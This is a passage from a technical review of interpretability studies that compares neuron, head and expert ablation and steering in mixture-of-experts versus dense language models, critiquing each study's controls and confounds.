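Comparing single weights avoids the problems of pruning. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set one MLP weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and used a language model to write a rule describing those places. They restored the weight only where the rule applied. A rule passed if this recovered at least 75% of the lost performance and restoring the weight everywhere else recovered at most 25%. To exclude rules that apply almost everywhere, they also required each rule to cover no more than half of the text.

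On text not used to write the rules, 15% of the non-zero weights in a model from Gao and colleagues passed reliably. In a matched pair of story models, 9.6% passed in the sparse model and 1.5% in the dense one. Single weights also tended to have larger effects in the sparse models, and few weights in the dense models had a large effect on their own.

These are shares of the non-zero weights, and the sparse story model has only about 2% as many non-zero weights as its dense counterpart. If the samples are representative, the dense model has roughly eight times as many weights with a reliable rule as the sparse model, but they are scattered among far more weights without one.

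## Neurons and attention heads in mixture-of-experts models compared with dense ones

Weight-sparse models are still small and experimental, but mixture-of-experts (MoE) models are already in wide use. Most of an MoE model's neurons play no part in processing a given token. Removing 1% of its neurons can therefore be a much smaller or much larger intervention than removing 1% of a dense model's neurons.

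### Total neurons and neurons in use

When the router sends a token to its *k* highest-scoring experts, it also gives each of them a routing weight p_e. The layer then adds up their weighted outputs:

$$\mathrm{MoE}(\mathbf{x})=\sum_{e\,\in\,\text{top }k}p_e(\mathbf{x})\,\mathrm{MLP}_e(\mathbf{x}).$$

Some models, such as DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3.5, also have shared experts, which process every token regardless of routing. Every attention head also runs on every token, as in a dense model.

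The effect of zeroing a neuron in an expert depends on the routing weight. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5, and its column of the down-projection has length 2. In a dense model, zeroing it removes a vector of length 10 from the residual stream. In an expert with a routing weight of 0.1, zeroing it removes a vector of length 1. If the router picks other experts, zeroing it removes nothing. Expert neurons aren't necessarily weaker, because training may compensate with larger activations or longer columns, but their activations alone don't show how much they contribute.

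*Deconstructing Pre-training* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares OLMoE-1B-7B, an MoE model without shared experts, with OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same laboratory. The counts below follow from the configurations listed in the paper. A neuron is "in use" for a token if the model computes its activation for that token.

| | OLMoE-1B-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 16 | 32 |
| Neurons per layer | 64 experts × 1,024 | 11,008 |
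| Neurons in total | 1,048,576 | 352,256 |
| Neurons in use for one token | 131,072 (8 experts per layer) | 352,256 |
| 1% of all neurons | 10,486 | 3,523 |
| Attention heads, all in use | 256 | 1,024 |

Removing 1% of all neurons means removing 10,486 from OLMoE and 3,523 from OLMo. If OLMoE's removed neurons are evenly spread over the experts, only an eighth of them, about 1,311, are in experts that a given token uses. That is 1% of the neurons in use, the same share as in OLMo, but far fewer neurons. If all 10,486 are in experts that the token uses, the intervention removes 8% of the neurons in use, about three times as many neurons as in OLMo. The intervention removes equal numbers of in-use neurons from the two models when about a third of OLMoE's removed neurons are in experts that the token uses.

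Neurons with high importance scores are usually spread very unevenly across experts. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, ranked the neurons of six MoE models, including a chat version of OLMoE, by how much each contributes on text from one domain, such as code or mathematics. They then selected the top 1% in each layer. The 10% of experts with the most of these neurons contained between 53% and 84% of them.

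The router also tends to send a domain's text to the experts that hold that domain's neurons. In OLMoE, experts with a disproportionate number of one domain's neurons made up 17% of all experts but received 30% of the router's choices on that domain's text. On average, such an expert was active on about 21% of the domain's tokens, compared with 12.5% for a typical expert. Removing OLMoE's top 1% of neurons therefore probably affects more than 1,311 neurons per token, but these figures don't show how many more.

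### Removing the top heads and neurons from OLMoE and OLMo

Wang and colleagues tested both models on 906 examples of 12 relations, such as a country and its capital, a word and its first letter, or a fruit and the colour inside it. They measured performance with HIT@10, the share of prompts for which the correct word is among the model's ten most likely next tokens. They measured a neuron's importance by how much adding its output to the residual stream raises the correct word's log-probability. A neuron in an expert that the router didn't pick has no output, so its importance is zero on that prompt.

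They then masked the most important heads or neurons and measured how far HIT@10 fell. The drops appear to be relative to the intact model's score, so a 50% drop would take a model from 80% to 40%.

| Components removed | Drop in OLMoE | Drop in OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| The top attention head | 0.06% | 16.46% |
| The top ten attention heads | 9.44% | 50.43% |
| The top 1% of neurons | 35.47% | 96.19% |

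Wang and colleagues conclude that sparsity leads a model to spread its knowledge over more components. The differences in their results are large, but the two models differ in much more than architecture. OLMo and OLMoE have similar total sizes, but OLMo uses about 7 billion parameters on every token and OLMoE about 1.3 billion. OLMoE was trained on 5 trillion tokens with more code and mathematics, and OLMo on 2.5 trillion tokens of mostly general text. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the difference in data may confound the comparison.

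OLMoE's longer training may explain some of the gap. The drops seem to be averages over each model's training checkpoints, and OLMoE's drop from losing ten heads shrank as training went on. If OLMoE's average includes checkpoints from the second half of its run, it covers a stage of training that OLMo never reached.

The experiment also has no random control, so it is hard to tell how much of OLMo's 96% drop comes from losing particular facts. Some neurons matter on a large share of all prompts, like the four that Shilov and colleagues had to keep in their circuit for "an". If OLMo's top 1% contains many such neurons, removing them could badly damage its predictions on any text, and that alone would push the right word out of the top ten.

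HIT@10 also misses many changes of answer. If removing a head moves the right word from first place to ninth, the model's top answer has changed, but the prompt still counts as a hit. Removing OLMoE's top head could therefore change an answer even though HIT@10 drops by only 0.06%.

Wang and colleagues also found that importance was more concentrated in OLMoE than in OLMo. They measured how much each neuron's importance grew from one saved copy of the model to the next. The 1% of neurons that grew most accounted for 49% of the total growth in OLMoE, compared with 26% in OLMo. This seems to conflict with their other result, because one would expect losing such a concentrated core to do more damage, not less.

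The difference between total neurons and neurons in use may explain part of this. Suppose the test prompts use only an eighth of OLMoE's neurons. The top 1% of all neurons is then the top 8% of those that could gain any importance, and the top 8% of a group accounts for more of its total importance than the top 1% does. The concentration figures for the two models, like the removals, are therefore not directly comparable.

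### Groups of attention heads

The problem of unused neurons does not arise with attention heads. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, looked for groups of heads that work together in OLMoE and in two dense models, Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B. Xu recorded how strongly each head focused on a single token in each of 2,000 examples, then clustered heads that tended to be unusually focused in the same examples.

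Attention heads can be focused at the same time without doing anything useful together, so Xu zeroed the outputs of one group of heads per test and compared the damage with that from zeroing five random groups of the same size. Some tests used artificial text with repeated patterns, and others used natural text.

| Model and text | Heads removed | Change in loss | Change in loss, random heads | Change in the correct token's logit |
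|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, artificial | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 | −1.57 |
| Pythia 1B, artificial | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 | −0.64 |
| OLMo 1B, natural | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 | −4.88 |
| Pythia 1B, natural | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 | −3.00 |
| OLMoE, natural, 637 examples used to find the group | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 | −1.52 |
| OLMoE, natural, the other 1,363 examples | 22 | −1.25 | −0.20 | +0.24 |

In the dense models, removing a group did more damage than removing random heads in all four tests, although Xu calls the Pythia result on artificial text a weak pass. In OLMoE, removing the group of 22 heads lowered the loss, meaning the model's predictions improved, and the improvement was larger on examples that were not used to find the group. Xu counts this as a failure and suggests that these heads mostly add noise.

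The result for the 637 examples is less clear than that verdict implies. The correct token's logit fell by 1.52, more than it did with random heads. Xu describes this as a change in the wrong direction, but by Xu's own criteria a fall in that logit is a sign of damage.

Loss may be a poor measure on this text. The dense models ranked the correct token first on about 28% of the natural examples, but their average loss was about 6, equivalent to a probability of about 0.25% for the correct token. They must have been confidently wrong on many of the other examples. Removing heads can make a model less confident in its wrong predictions, which lowers the loss even if the correct token's logit also falls. This would also explain why removing random heads lowered the loss in all three models.

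The group in OLMoE was also a weaker candidate from the start. On natural text, the clustering at first found almost nothing that matched known types of head. Xu then sorted the examples into four sets by which experts the router had used, and searched each separately. One set gave a signal well above that of random sets, but its best group spanned eight layers, and only two of the group's 22 heads were of a recognisable type.

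Xu also warns that zeroing heads is a destructive intervention, and that using mean ablation or patching instead could even reverse the difference between dense and MoE models. Zeroing a head removes any steady signal it contributes, as it did in Yavuz's capital experiment, and dense and MoE models may differ in how much they rely on such signals.

Other heads in OLMoE clearly do matter. Xu identified the heads that attend mainly to the first token in the finished model and zeroed them in five earlier training checkpoints. In each checkpoint, accuracy was 4.9 to 9.1 standard deviations lower than when random heads were zeroed, though this standard deviation is only a rough estimate from five random groups. Xu's experiment therefore suggests that one way of finding head groups failed in one MoE model, but gives little evidence about whether such groups exist.

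### Zeroing neurons inside experts

Zhou and colleagues tested whether MoE models depend on the neurons that contribute most in a domain. They zeroed the top 10% in each layer, leaving any shared experts unchanged, and ran the model on tests from the same domain. For comparison, they zeroed a random 10%. The table gives scores in per cent for OLMoE and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Where there are two numbers, Zhou and colleagues had ranked the neurons once on free-form text and once on multiple-choice questions.

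| Test | OLMoE, intact | Random 10% zeroed | Top 10% zeroed | Qwen3.5, intact | Random 10% zeroed | Top 10% zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code) | 37.2 | 21.3 | 0 | 98.2 | 93.3 | 0 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 68.2 | 54.4 | 0 and 0 | 97.1 | 96.6 | 1.0 and 0.6 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 80.8 | 77.8 | 44.8 and 48.1 | 82.6 | 80.8 | 77.0 and 69.5 |

All six models lost nearly all their ability to write code, and their scores on GSM8K fell to about 1% or less. Zeroing the 10% of neurons with the lowest importance across domains changed scores on the code and mathematics tests by less than five points. Zeroing a domain's top neurons did more damage than zeroing random neurons in 94 of 96 comparisons across all models and tests. In the two exceptions, a weak model's score on medical questions rose because it had stopped answering "maybe" to nearly everything.

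Zhou and colleagues conclude that the losses come from which neurons they removed, not from how many. That is true of the total number removed, but they didn't match how many of the removed neurons were in use. In each layer of Qwen3.5, 8 of 256 routed experts are active for a token, with 512 neurons each, so 4,096 routed neurons are in use. The top 10% contains 13,107 neurons, more than three times as many. Removing a random 10% takes out about 410 of the 4,096, while removing the top 10% could in principle take out all of them. In OLMoE, the top 10% of a layer contains 80% as many neurons as are in use.

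A fairer control would take random neurons from the same experts, in the same numbers. Zhou and colleagues used this idea elsewhere in the study, when they compared the top neurons from two samples of text in the same domain, at a cut-off of 6.25%. The overlap was 58% to 74%, which is 22 to 40 percentage points higher than if the two samples had matched only in how many neurons to take from each expert. The ranking therefore identifies particular neurons as well as busy experts, but we don't know how much each contributed to the loss of skills.

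They also tested each damaged model only on the domain whose neurons they had zeroed. A model that could no longer write coherent text would also score zero on code. The top neurons for different domains overlapped by only 15% to 24%, which suggests some separation but doesn't guarantee that zeroing one domain's neurons leaves other skills intact.

### Shared experts and idle neurons

Many neurons do very little, even in an active expert. In *Uncovering Intra-expert Activation Sparsity for Efficient Mixture-of-Expert Model Execution*, Park, Gu and colleagues (2026) zeroed the neurons with the smallest activations at each token in eight MoE models. They increased the number until the average score on five multiple-choice tests fell to 95% of its original value. At that point, 26.5% of the neurons in active experts were zeroed in the smallest model (1 billion parameters) and 90.8% in the largest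 (400 billion).

Neurons in shared experts mattered more than those in routed experts. When Park and colleagues left the shared experts intact, the models could lose many more of their other neurons. In Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, keeping fewer than 2% of the neurons in the active routed experts was enough. Each layer of that model has eight active routed experts with 1,024 neurons each, so 2% is about 160 of 8,192 neurons.

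The selection of these 160 neurons changes at every token, so they are not a circuit in the usual sense. Over a whole text, the model may use a large part of its neurons. The result shows that a search limited to routed experts could miss the neurons that matter most. It also shows that neurons counted as "in use" can be nearly inactive. In one expert of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, about 55% of activations were practically zero.

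Dense models also have many neurons that are almost inactive. Counting all 352,256 neurons in OLMo as in use therefore overstates how many influence a given answer, so even comparing an MoE and a dense model with the same number of neurons in use would be only approximate. Matching the total size of the removed contributions would be better.

### Peak activations

A model could depend heavily on a few units because those units have extreme values. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, ran 24 models on 5,000 texts and recorded the largest absolute value at any monitored point in each model. The MoE model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B peaked at 132, 14 times lower than the dense Qwen3.5-27B. In a similar Qwen3 pair, the MoE model peaked at 1,512 and the dense model at 35,328.

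This weakly suggests that dense models have more extreme single units. There are only two pairs, and the models in each may have differed in training. Another MoE model, gpt-oss-20b, peaked at 43,008, higher than either dense Qwen model. In 22 of the 24 models, the peak was in the residual stream, so it was a coordinate of a layer's running total, not an MLP neuron's activation. A large value also doesn't show that changing it would change the model's answer.

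### Wider spread or a smaller intervention

OLMoE may have degraded less than OLMo because it spreads its knowledge over more components, or because the test removed fewer of the components it was using. The second explanation can't explain the results for attention heads, because every head is in use on every token. Ten heads are 3.9% of OLMoE's heads and only 1.0% of OLMo's, yet OLMoE still did much better.

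Those results are the best evidence here that OLMoE depends less on a few components, but they come from a single pair of models. The experts are in the MLP blocks, not the attention blocks, so a difference between attention heads could come from the longer training or the different data. It could also arise if the ranking method was worse at finding OLMoE's important heads, which a comparison with random heads would have helped to check.

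Whether the neuron results show that the behaviour is more widely spread in OLMoE than in OLMo depends on where OLMoE's 10,486 removed neurons were. If they were evenly distributed across experts, OLMoE lost 1,311 neurons in use per token while OLMo lost 3,523, and this difference could explain much of why OLMoE's score fell less. If more than a third were in active experts, OLMoE lost more neurons in use than OLMo, and a much larger share of them, so its far smaller drop in score would be good evidence of wider spread.

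The ranking favours neurons in experts that the test prompts use often, which raises the number in use. But the prompts cover 12 relations, and the router may send them to different experts. A neuron that ranks highly because of prompts about capitals may be inactive on a prompt about fruit, which lowers the number. Zhou and colleagues' figures make a completely even spread across experts unlikely, so the smaller number of neurons in use probably explains less of the gap than the simple arithmetic suggests.

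Engmann and colleagues found that removing whole experts from one layer of OLMoE usually did little damage, which also fits with skills being spread across more units. Zhou and colleagues saw performance on code and mathematics collapse, but this doesn't contradict a wider spread, because they may have removed most of the neurons that those skills use. All of these experiments measure the damage from removing a chosen number of units, so they don't show how many neurons or heads it takes to flip an answer in an MoE model.

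A more direct test would be to train a dense model and an MoE model on the same text, then remove the same number of active neurons from each at every token. The removals should also change the length of the residual stream's update by the same amount in both models. Removing random neurons from the same experts would serve as the control. If the MoE model's performance still dropped less, its knowledge would be more widely spread. If the two drops became similar, the earlier gap would have come from comparing equal percentages of unequal totals.

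## Whole experts as the unit of intervention

Researchers can also alter whole experts in an MoE model instead of the neurons inside them, but the size of an expert varies between models. An expert has 1,024 neurons in OLMoE, 768 in Qwen3-30B-A3B, 14,336 in Mixtral 8x7B, and one in a small research model.

### Disabling an expert and changing the router's choice

A researcher can knock out an expert by setting its output to zero while the router still selects it, or can change the router's scores before it selects experts. Lowering an expert's score prevents its selection, and the next-best expert takes its place. Raising the score forces the expert in, displacing one that the router would have used.

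Suppose a layer uses two experts per token, A with a weight of 0.6 and B with 0.4. Knocking out A leaves only B's output, still multiplied by 0.4. If the researcher lowers A's score instead, the router might select B with a weight of 0.7 and a third expert, C, with 0.3. This also removes A's contribution, but it nearly doubles B's and adds C's. Studies describe both interventions as disabling or removing one expert, although the second also changes what other experts contribute.

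### Whether an expert does one job

An expert is a useful unit to count only if it does something fairly specific. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) argue in *The Expert Strikes Back* that experts do, and they begin by examining the neurons inside them. For each of 58 concepts, such as a part of speech or a type of code, they picked the *k* neurons whose average activations differed most between tokens with and without the concept, then trained a simple classifier to detect the concept from those neurons alone. They did this for every layer and every expert, with *k* from 1 to 64, and kept the best result.

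Across 12 models, one neuron in an MoE expert often detected a concept almost as well as many neurons together, while one neuron in a dense model often did poorly. Detection was better in models that use a smaller share of their experts. Mixtral, which uses 2 of 8 experts per layer, scored noticeably lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of 128. OLMoE also did better than the dense OLMo-7B.

Experiments on toy models suggest a reason. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then recover them. Networks that divided the 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts packed fewer features into each dimension than the dense network did, so the features interfered less. These networks all used between 20% and 25% of their experts at a time, so the comparison shows the effect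 of having more experts rather than of using a smaller share of them.

Part of the probing result may be due to how many candidates each model offered. Herbst and colleagues could choose the best from 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B and 256 in Mixtral, but from only a few dozen MLP blocks in a dense model. The top score among more candidates tends to be higher by chance, and the models with the sparsest routing have the most experts.

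They also tested each expert only on tokens the router sent to it. If 90% of those tokens contain the concept, a classifier that labels every token positive scores 0.95 on their measure, F1, where 1 is perfect. A neuron that detects a concept perfectly may still have little effect on the output, like the feature for "primary" that Arad and colleagues tried to steer with.

Herbst and colleagues then used a language model to describe what hundreds of experts do. The labels were often narrow, such as closing brackets in LaTeX or completing the names of Iranian districts. To test the labels, they took ten random experts from each of three layers of OLMoE and used each expert's label to generate 20 test cases. Each case has a trigger word that should activate the expert and a target word it should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is "the" and the target is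 "room". They ranked the layer's 64 experts by how much each one's output directly raised the target's logit.

In most cases the labelled expert ranked first or elsewhere in the top eight. The router didn't select it in about 80% of the cases written for other experts. But OLMoE uses only eight of the 64 experts in each layer for a given token, and the other 56 contribute nothing. Any selected expert that raises the target's logit is therefore in the top eight, so ranking there mainly shows that the label predicted the router's choice. Ranking first is better evidence, but the test didn't include removing an expert to see whether the model's prediction changed.

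Researchers also disagree about whether experts specialise in broad subjects such as biology, surface features of the text, or narrow tasks. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts perform narrow tasks. They grouped the vocabulary into clusters, varying the number from 10 to 5,000, and measured how far the words each expert promotes differ from the layer's average. In late layers, the difference was largest with 5,000 clusters. But splitting clusters more finely cannot lower this measure, so the result is weak evidence about whether experts are narrow or broad.

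Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) found instead that single experts respond to several unrelated things, and that only the path a token takes through experts in many layers has a clear meaning. If they are right, changing one expert in one layer should usually do little. Later work on forcing tokens through chosen experts builds on their findings.

### A knockout of one neuron

A single expert did have a large effect in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026). The models have 76 to 84 million parameters and eight layers of 1,024 experts each. Each expert projects the residual stream onto one direction, applies SiLU and writes the result along another direction, so it amounts to one neuron. The router makes about 12 selections per layer for each token.

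Ternovtsii and Bilak gave a model the prompt "The patient was diagnosed with a serious" and knocked out the most heavily weighted expert in one layer at a time. One of these knockouts cut the probability of "brain" as the next word from 15.6% to 3.9%. This is the largest knockout effect they report, so it doesn't show how much a typical expert in this model matters.

Another experiment stopped the router from selecting certain experts. Excluding one expert lowered the probability of words about time by 33.7%, and excluding another lowered the probability of words about place by 23.2%. Excluding up to 99 similar experts along with the time expert made no further difference. Excluding the experts chosen for numbers and for linking words such as "moreover" had almost no effect, because the router rarely selected them on the test prompts.

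Excluding one random expert had no effect either, but a random expert has only about a 1% chance of being active at a given token. A better control would exclude another expert that was active on the same prompt.

Ternovtsii and Bilak describe their experts as monosemantic (having a single meaning) by construction. But when they inspected the words each expert promotes, they classed only about 15% of the experts as clear specialists and 65% as moderately polysemantic (mixing several meanings). They don't claim that the results hold for models with billions of parameters or with larger experts.

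### Removing and forcing experts in Qwen3

In *What MoE Routing Controls*, Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) tested single experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which is several hundred times larger. They identified the experts to which the router most often sends religious words such as "prayer" and "scripture". Then they removed one of these experts from one layer, on prompts where the router had selected it, and compared the damage with the effect of removing another expert.

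On 42 prompts where the two experts' outputs had similar lengths, removing the religion expert lowered the probability of religious words by only 0.09 percentage points more than removing the other expert did. The confidence interval ran from 0.43 points more to 0.24 points less. A similar test with clock times also found no reliable difference, but the model already gave the answer a probability of 99.98%, which left almost no room for a drop. Athmaram and colleagues call the removal test inconclusive and suggest that the model may compensate for one missing expert.

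Forcing experts in many layers had a clearer effect. In each of 16 middle layers, the intervention raised the score of the expert that the router most often ranked first for religious words, and it did so at every generated token. This path of experts was built from Chinese words and tested on English ones, so the model couldn't succeed by repeating the words used to build it. The probability of religious words was 7.1 times as high as with a path of random experts, but it was still only 0.83%, and the generated text hardly changed. Of nine concepts, only religion and money showed a strong effect.

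Changing the format of the text was easier. In Python, a colon after a variable name introduces a type, and in a clock time it separates hours from minutes. When Athmaram and colleagues forced the Python colon onto the clock-time colon's path, the share of digits in the output rose from 9% to 79%, compared with 2% for a random path. Forcing the path for only the first four tokens raised it to 60%, probably because digits make further digits more likely.

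The effect also depends on the expert's weight. The router normally gives its top expert a weight of about 0.42, and forcing raised the chosen expert's weight to about 0.96. When Athmaram and colleagues set the weight to 0.42, the religion experts still raised the probability of religious words to 3.45 times its level in the unaltered model. At 0.125, an equal share among eight experts, the effect disappeared. Random experts activated as often as the religion experts had a much weaker effect at full strength, so activation frequency alone doesn't explain the result.

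The same intervention gave very different results in four models.

| Model | Routed experts used per layer | Concepts with their own path, out of six | Probability of religious words, relative to a random path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 6 | 7.1 times |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 4 of 60 | 3 | 3.2 times |
| OLMoE | 8 of 64 | 6 | 1.3 times |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 of 64 | 5 | 0.2 times |

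A random path isn't a neutral baseline, because forcing random experts can itself make religious words less likely. In one version of their OLMoE experiment, Athmaram and colleagues kept the experts' total weight at its normal level. Religious words were more likely with the religion path (0.30%) than with a random path (0.23%), but no more likely than with no intervention (0.32%).

### Disabling about twenty experts per question

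Disabling a small group of experts chosen for one question can remove a fact from a model. In *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) asked two models the same factual questions in 12 to 42 languages. The models often answered a question correctly in some languages but not in others. For each question, the researchers looked for experts that had more weight in the languages where the answer was correct.

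They left out the first and last layers, which mostly handle the language itself, and about 5% of experts that were important on many questions. They kept at most 25 experts per question. They then gave each of these experts the lowest router score in its layer, so that other experts replaced it, and asked the question again.

| | GLM-4.5-Air | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Routed experts in total | 5,760 | 6,144 |
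| Experts disabled per question, on average | 20.4 | 16.7 |
| Correct answers lost | 48.0% | 35.5% |
| Correct answers lost with another question's experts disabled | 7.3% | 7.4% |
| Correct answers lost with random experts disabled | 5.0% | 4.4% |

GLM-4.5-Air could no longer answer 69 of the 381 questions in any language. The low figures for another question's experts suggest that the chosen experts matter for particular facts rather than for answering questions in general.

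The controls are weaker than they look. For each token, both models use only 8 of the 128 routed experts in a layer, so only about one of 20 random experts is in use. Experts chosen for another question may also be mostly idle on the question being tested. Bandarkar and colleagues chose experts for their weight on the question itself, so the real intervention probably disabled more active experts than either control did. A matched control would disable other experts with equal weight on the same question.

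The method also works only on facts that the model knows in some languages and not in others. Disabling experts was much less effective when the model had answered correctly in more than 80% of languages, so well-known facts may take more experts to remove. Bandarkar and colleagues tried limits from 5 to 65 experts and found little gain beyond 25, but they didn't search for the fewest experts that would remove each answer.

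In a brief test, raising the same experts' scores in all languages didn't improve the answers. The paper suggests that the experts rely on information from earlier layers that was missing when the model failed.

### Making a model follow a supplied document

Changing broader behaviours has involved many more experts. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation*, tried to make models answer from a supplied document instead of memory, for example when the document falsely states that Google developed the iPod. They gave each model questions with and without a document and measured how often the router used each expert. They then disabled experts that were more active without the document and, in some models, forced on a few that were more active with it.

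| | Qwen3-30B-A3B | OLMoE | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts disabled | 500 of 6,144 | 50 of 1,024 | 100 of 256 |
| Experts forced on | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Follows a false statement (MQuAKE) | 81% → 97% | 97% → 94% | 47% → 74% |
| Recognises that the document lacks the answer | 47% → 59% | 26% → 38% | 49% → 28% |
| Ordinary reading comprehension | 95% → 95% | 84% → 83% | 95% → 88% |

The paper's headline gain of 27 points is Mixtral's result on MQuAKE, a test with false statements. It required changing 43% of the model's experts, and Mixtral did worse on the other two tests in the table. Qwen3's improvement is more convincing because its reading comprehension didn't decline. These results compare each altered model with the original, not with a model that has the same number of randomly chosen experts disabled, so they don't show how much the choice of experts mattered.

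Fayyaz and colleagues mostly disabled experts, because Qwen3 lost fluency sooner when they forced experts to activate. A forced expert runs on every token, even where it isn't useful, whereas the router can still choose from many other experts when one is disabled.

### Why the results differ

These interventions differed considerably in size when measured in neurons. The last column converts experts to neurons using the models' published configurations. It counts only neurons inside the disabled or forced experts, not those in the experts that replaced them or that they displaced.

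| Intervention | Model | Experts | Neurons per expert | Neurons in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knockout, Ternovtsii and Bilak | Their own small model | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Removal, Athmaram and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 768 | 768 |
| Forced religion path, Athmaram and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 16 | 768 | 12,288 |
| Lost facts, Bandarkar and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 16.7 | 768 | about 12,800 |
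| Lost facts, Bandarkar and colleagues | GLM-4.5-Air | 20.4 | 1,408 | about 28,700 |
| Document use, Fayyaz and colleagues | OLMoE | 50 | 1,024 | 51,200 |
| Document use, Fayyaz and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 500 | 768 | 384,000 |

Knocking out one neuron did more than removing 768, which expert size doesn't explain. Each expert's share of the computation may explain part of the difference. The small model makes about 96 expert selections per token (12 in each of eight layers), so one expert accounts for about 1% of them. Qwen3 makes 384, so one expert accounts for about 0.3%. How the studies report their results also matters, since the fall for "brain" is a single large effect, while the result for religious words is an average over prompts.

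Routing width, the number of experts used per token, is another possible cause. Athmaram and colleagues suggest that wider routing gives each concept its own path, which makes the concept easier to steer, but their results don't fit this well. OLMoE, which uses eight experts per layer and has separate paths for all six concepts, barely responded to steering. Qwen1.5-MoE responded more, even though it uses only four experts per layer and has separate paths for only three of the concepts.

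They also suggest that the shared experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite leave no routed expert with enough influence to steer a concept. Shared experts may weaken an intervention, but they don't prevent it from working. Qwen1.5-MoE has them too, and GLM-4.5-Air, which has one in each MoE layer, lost a larger share of its correct answers than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has none.

Compensation fits more of the evidence. When a researcher blocks an expert at the router, the router immediately selects another, and later layers can make up for some of the remaining loss through self-repair. This would explain why removing one expert from Qwen3 did so little, and it fits the small average damage that Engmann and colleagues saw when they removed up to seven of eight active experts from most of the OLMoE layers they tested. Zeroing important neurons across many experts, as Zhou and colleagues did, also damages the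 possible replacements.

Bandarkar and colleagues found a possible sign of such rerouting. After they disabled experts, the models got 3% to 4% of their previously wrong answers right, compared with the 1% to 2% of answers that change between ordinary runs. They think the models sometimes reached the right answer by another route. Disabling random experts produced about as many of these gains, so the gains could also come from disturbing the models in general.

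Spreading an intervention over many layers seems to overcome some of this compensation. Bandarkar and colleagues disabled about 17 experts across 36 layers of Qwen3, or roughly one for every two layers. The router therefore nearly always had plenty of alternatives within a layer, but the damage probably built up from one layer to the next. Athmaram and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they forced experts. Steering only the few experts shared by a concept's Chinese and English words raised the concept's probability to 2 to 4 times the random level, compared with 17 to 28 times when they steered the whole middle band.

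The neuron totals are probably far higher than the number needed for these effects, since Park, Gu and colleagues found that many neurons do little even in an active expert. Many of the 12,800 neurons that Bandarkar and colleagues disabled in Qwen3 may therefore have been unrelated to the lost fact. Nobody appears to have tested whether zeroing a few neurons inside those experts would remove the same answers.
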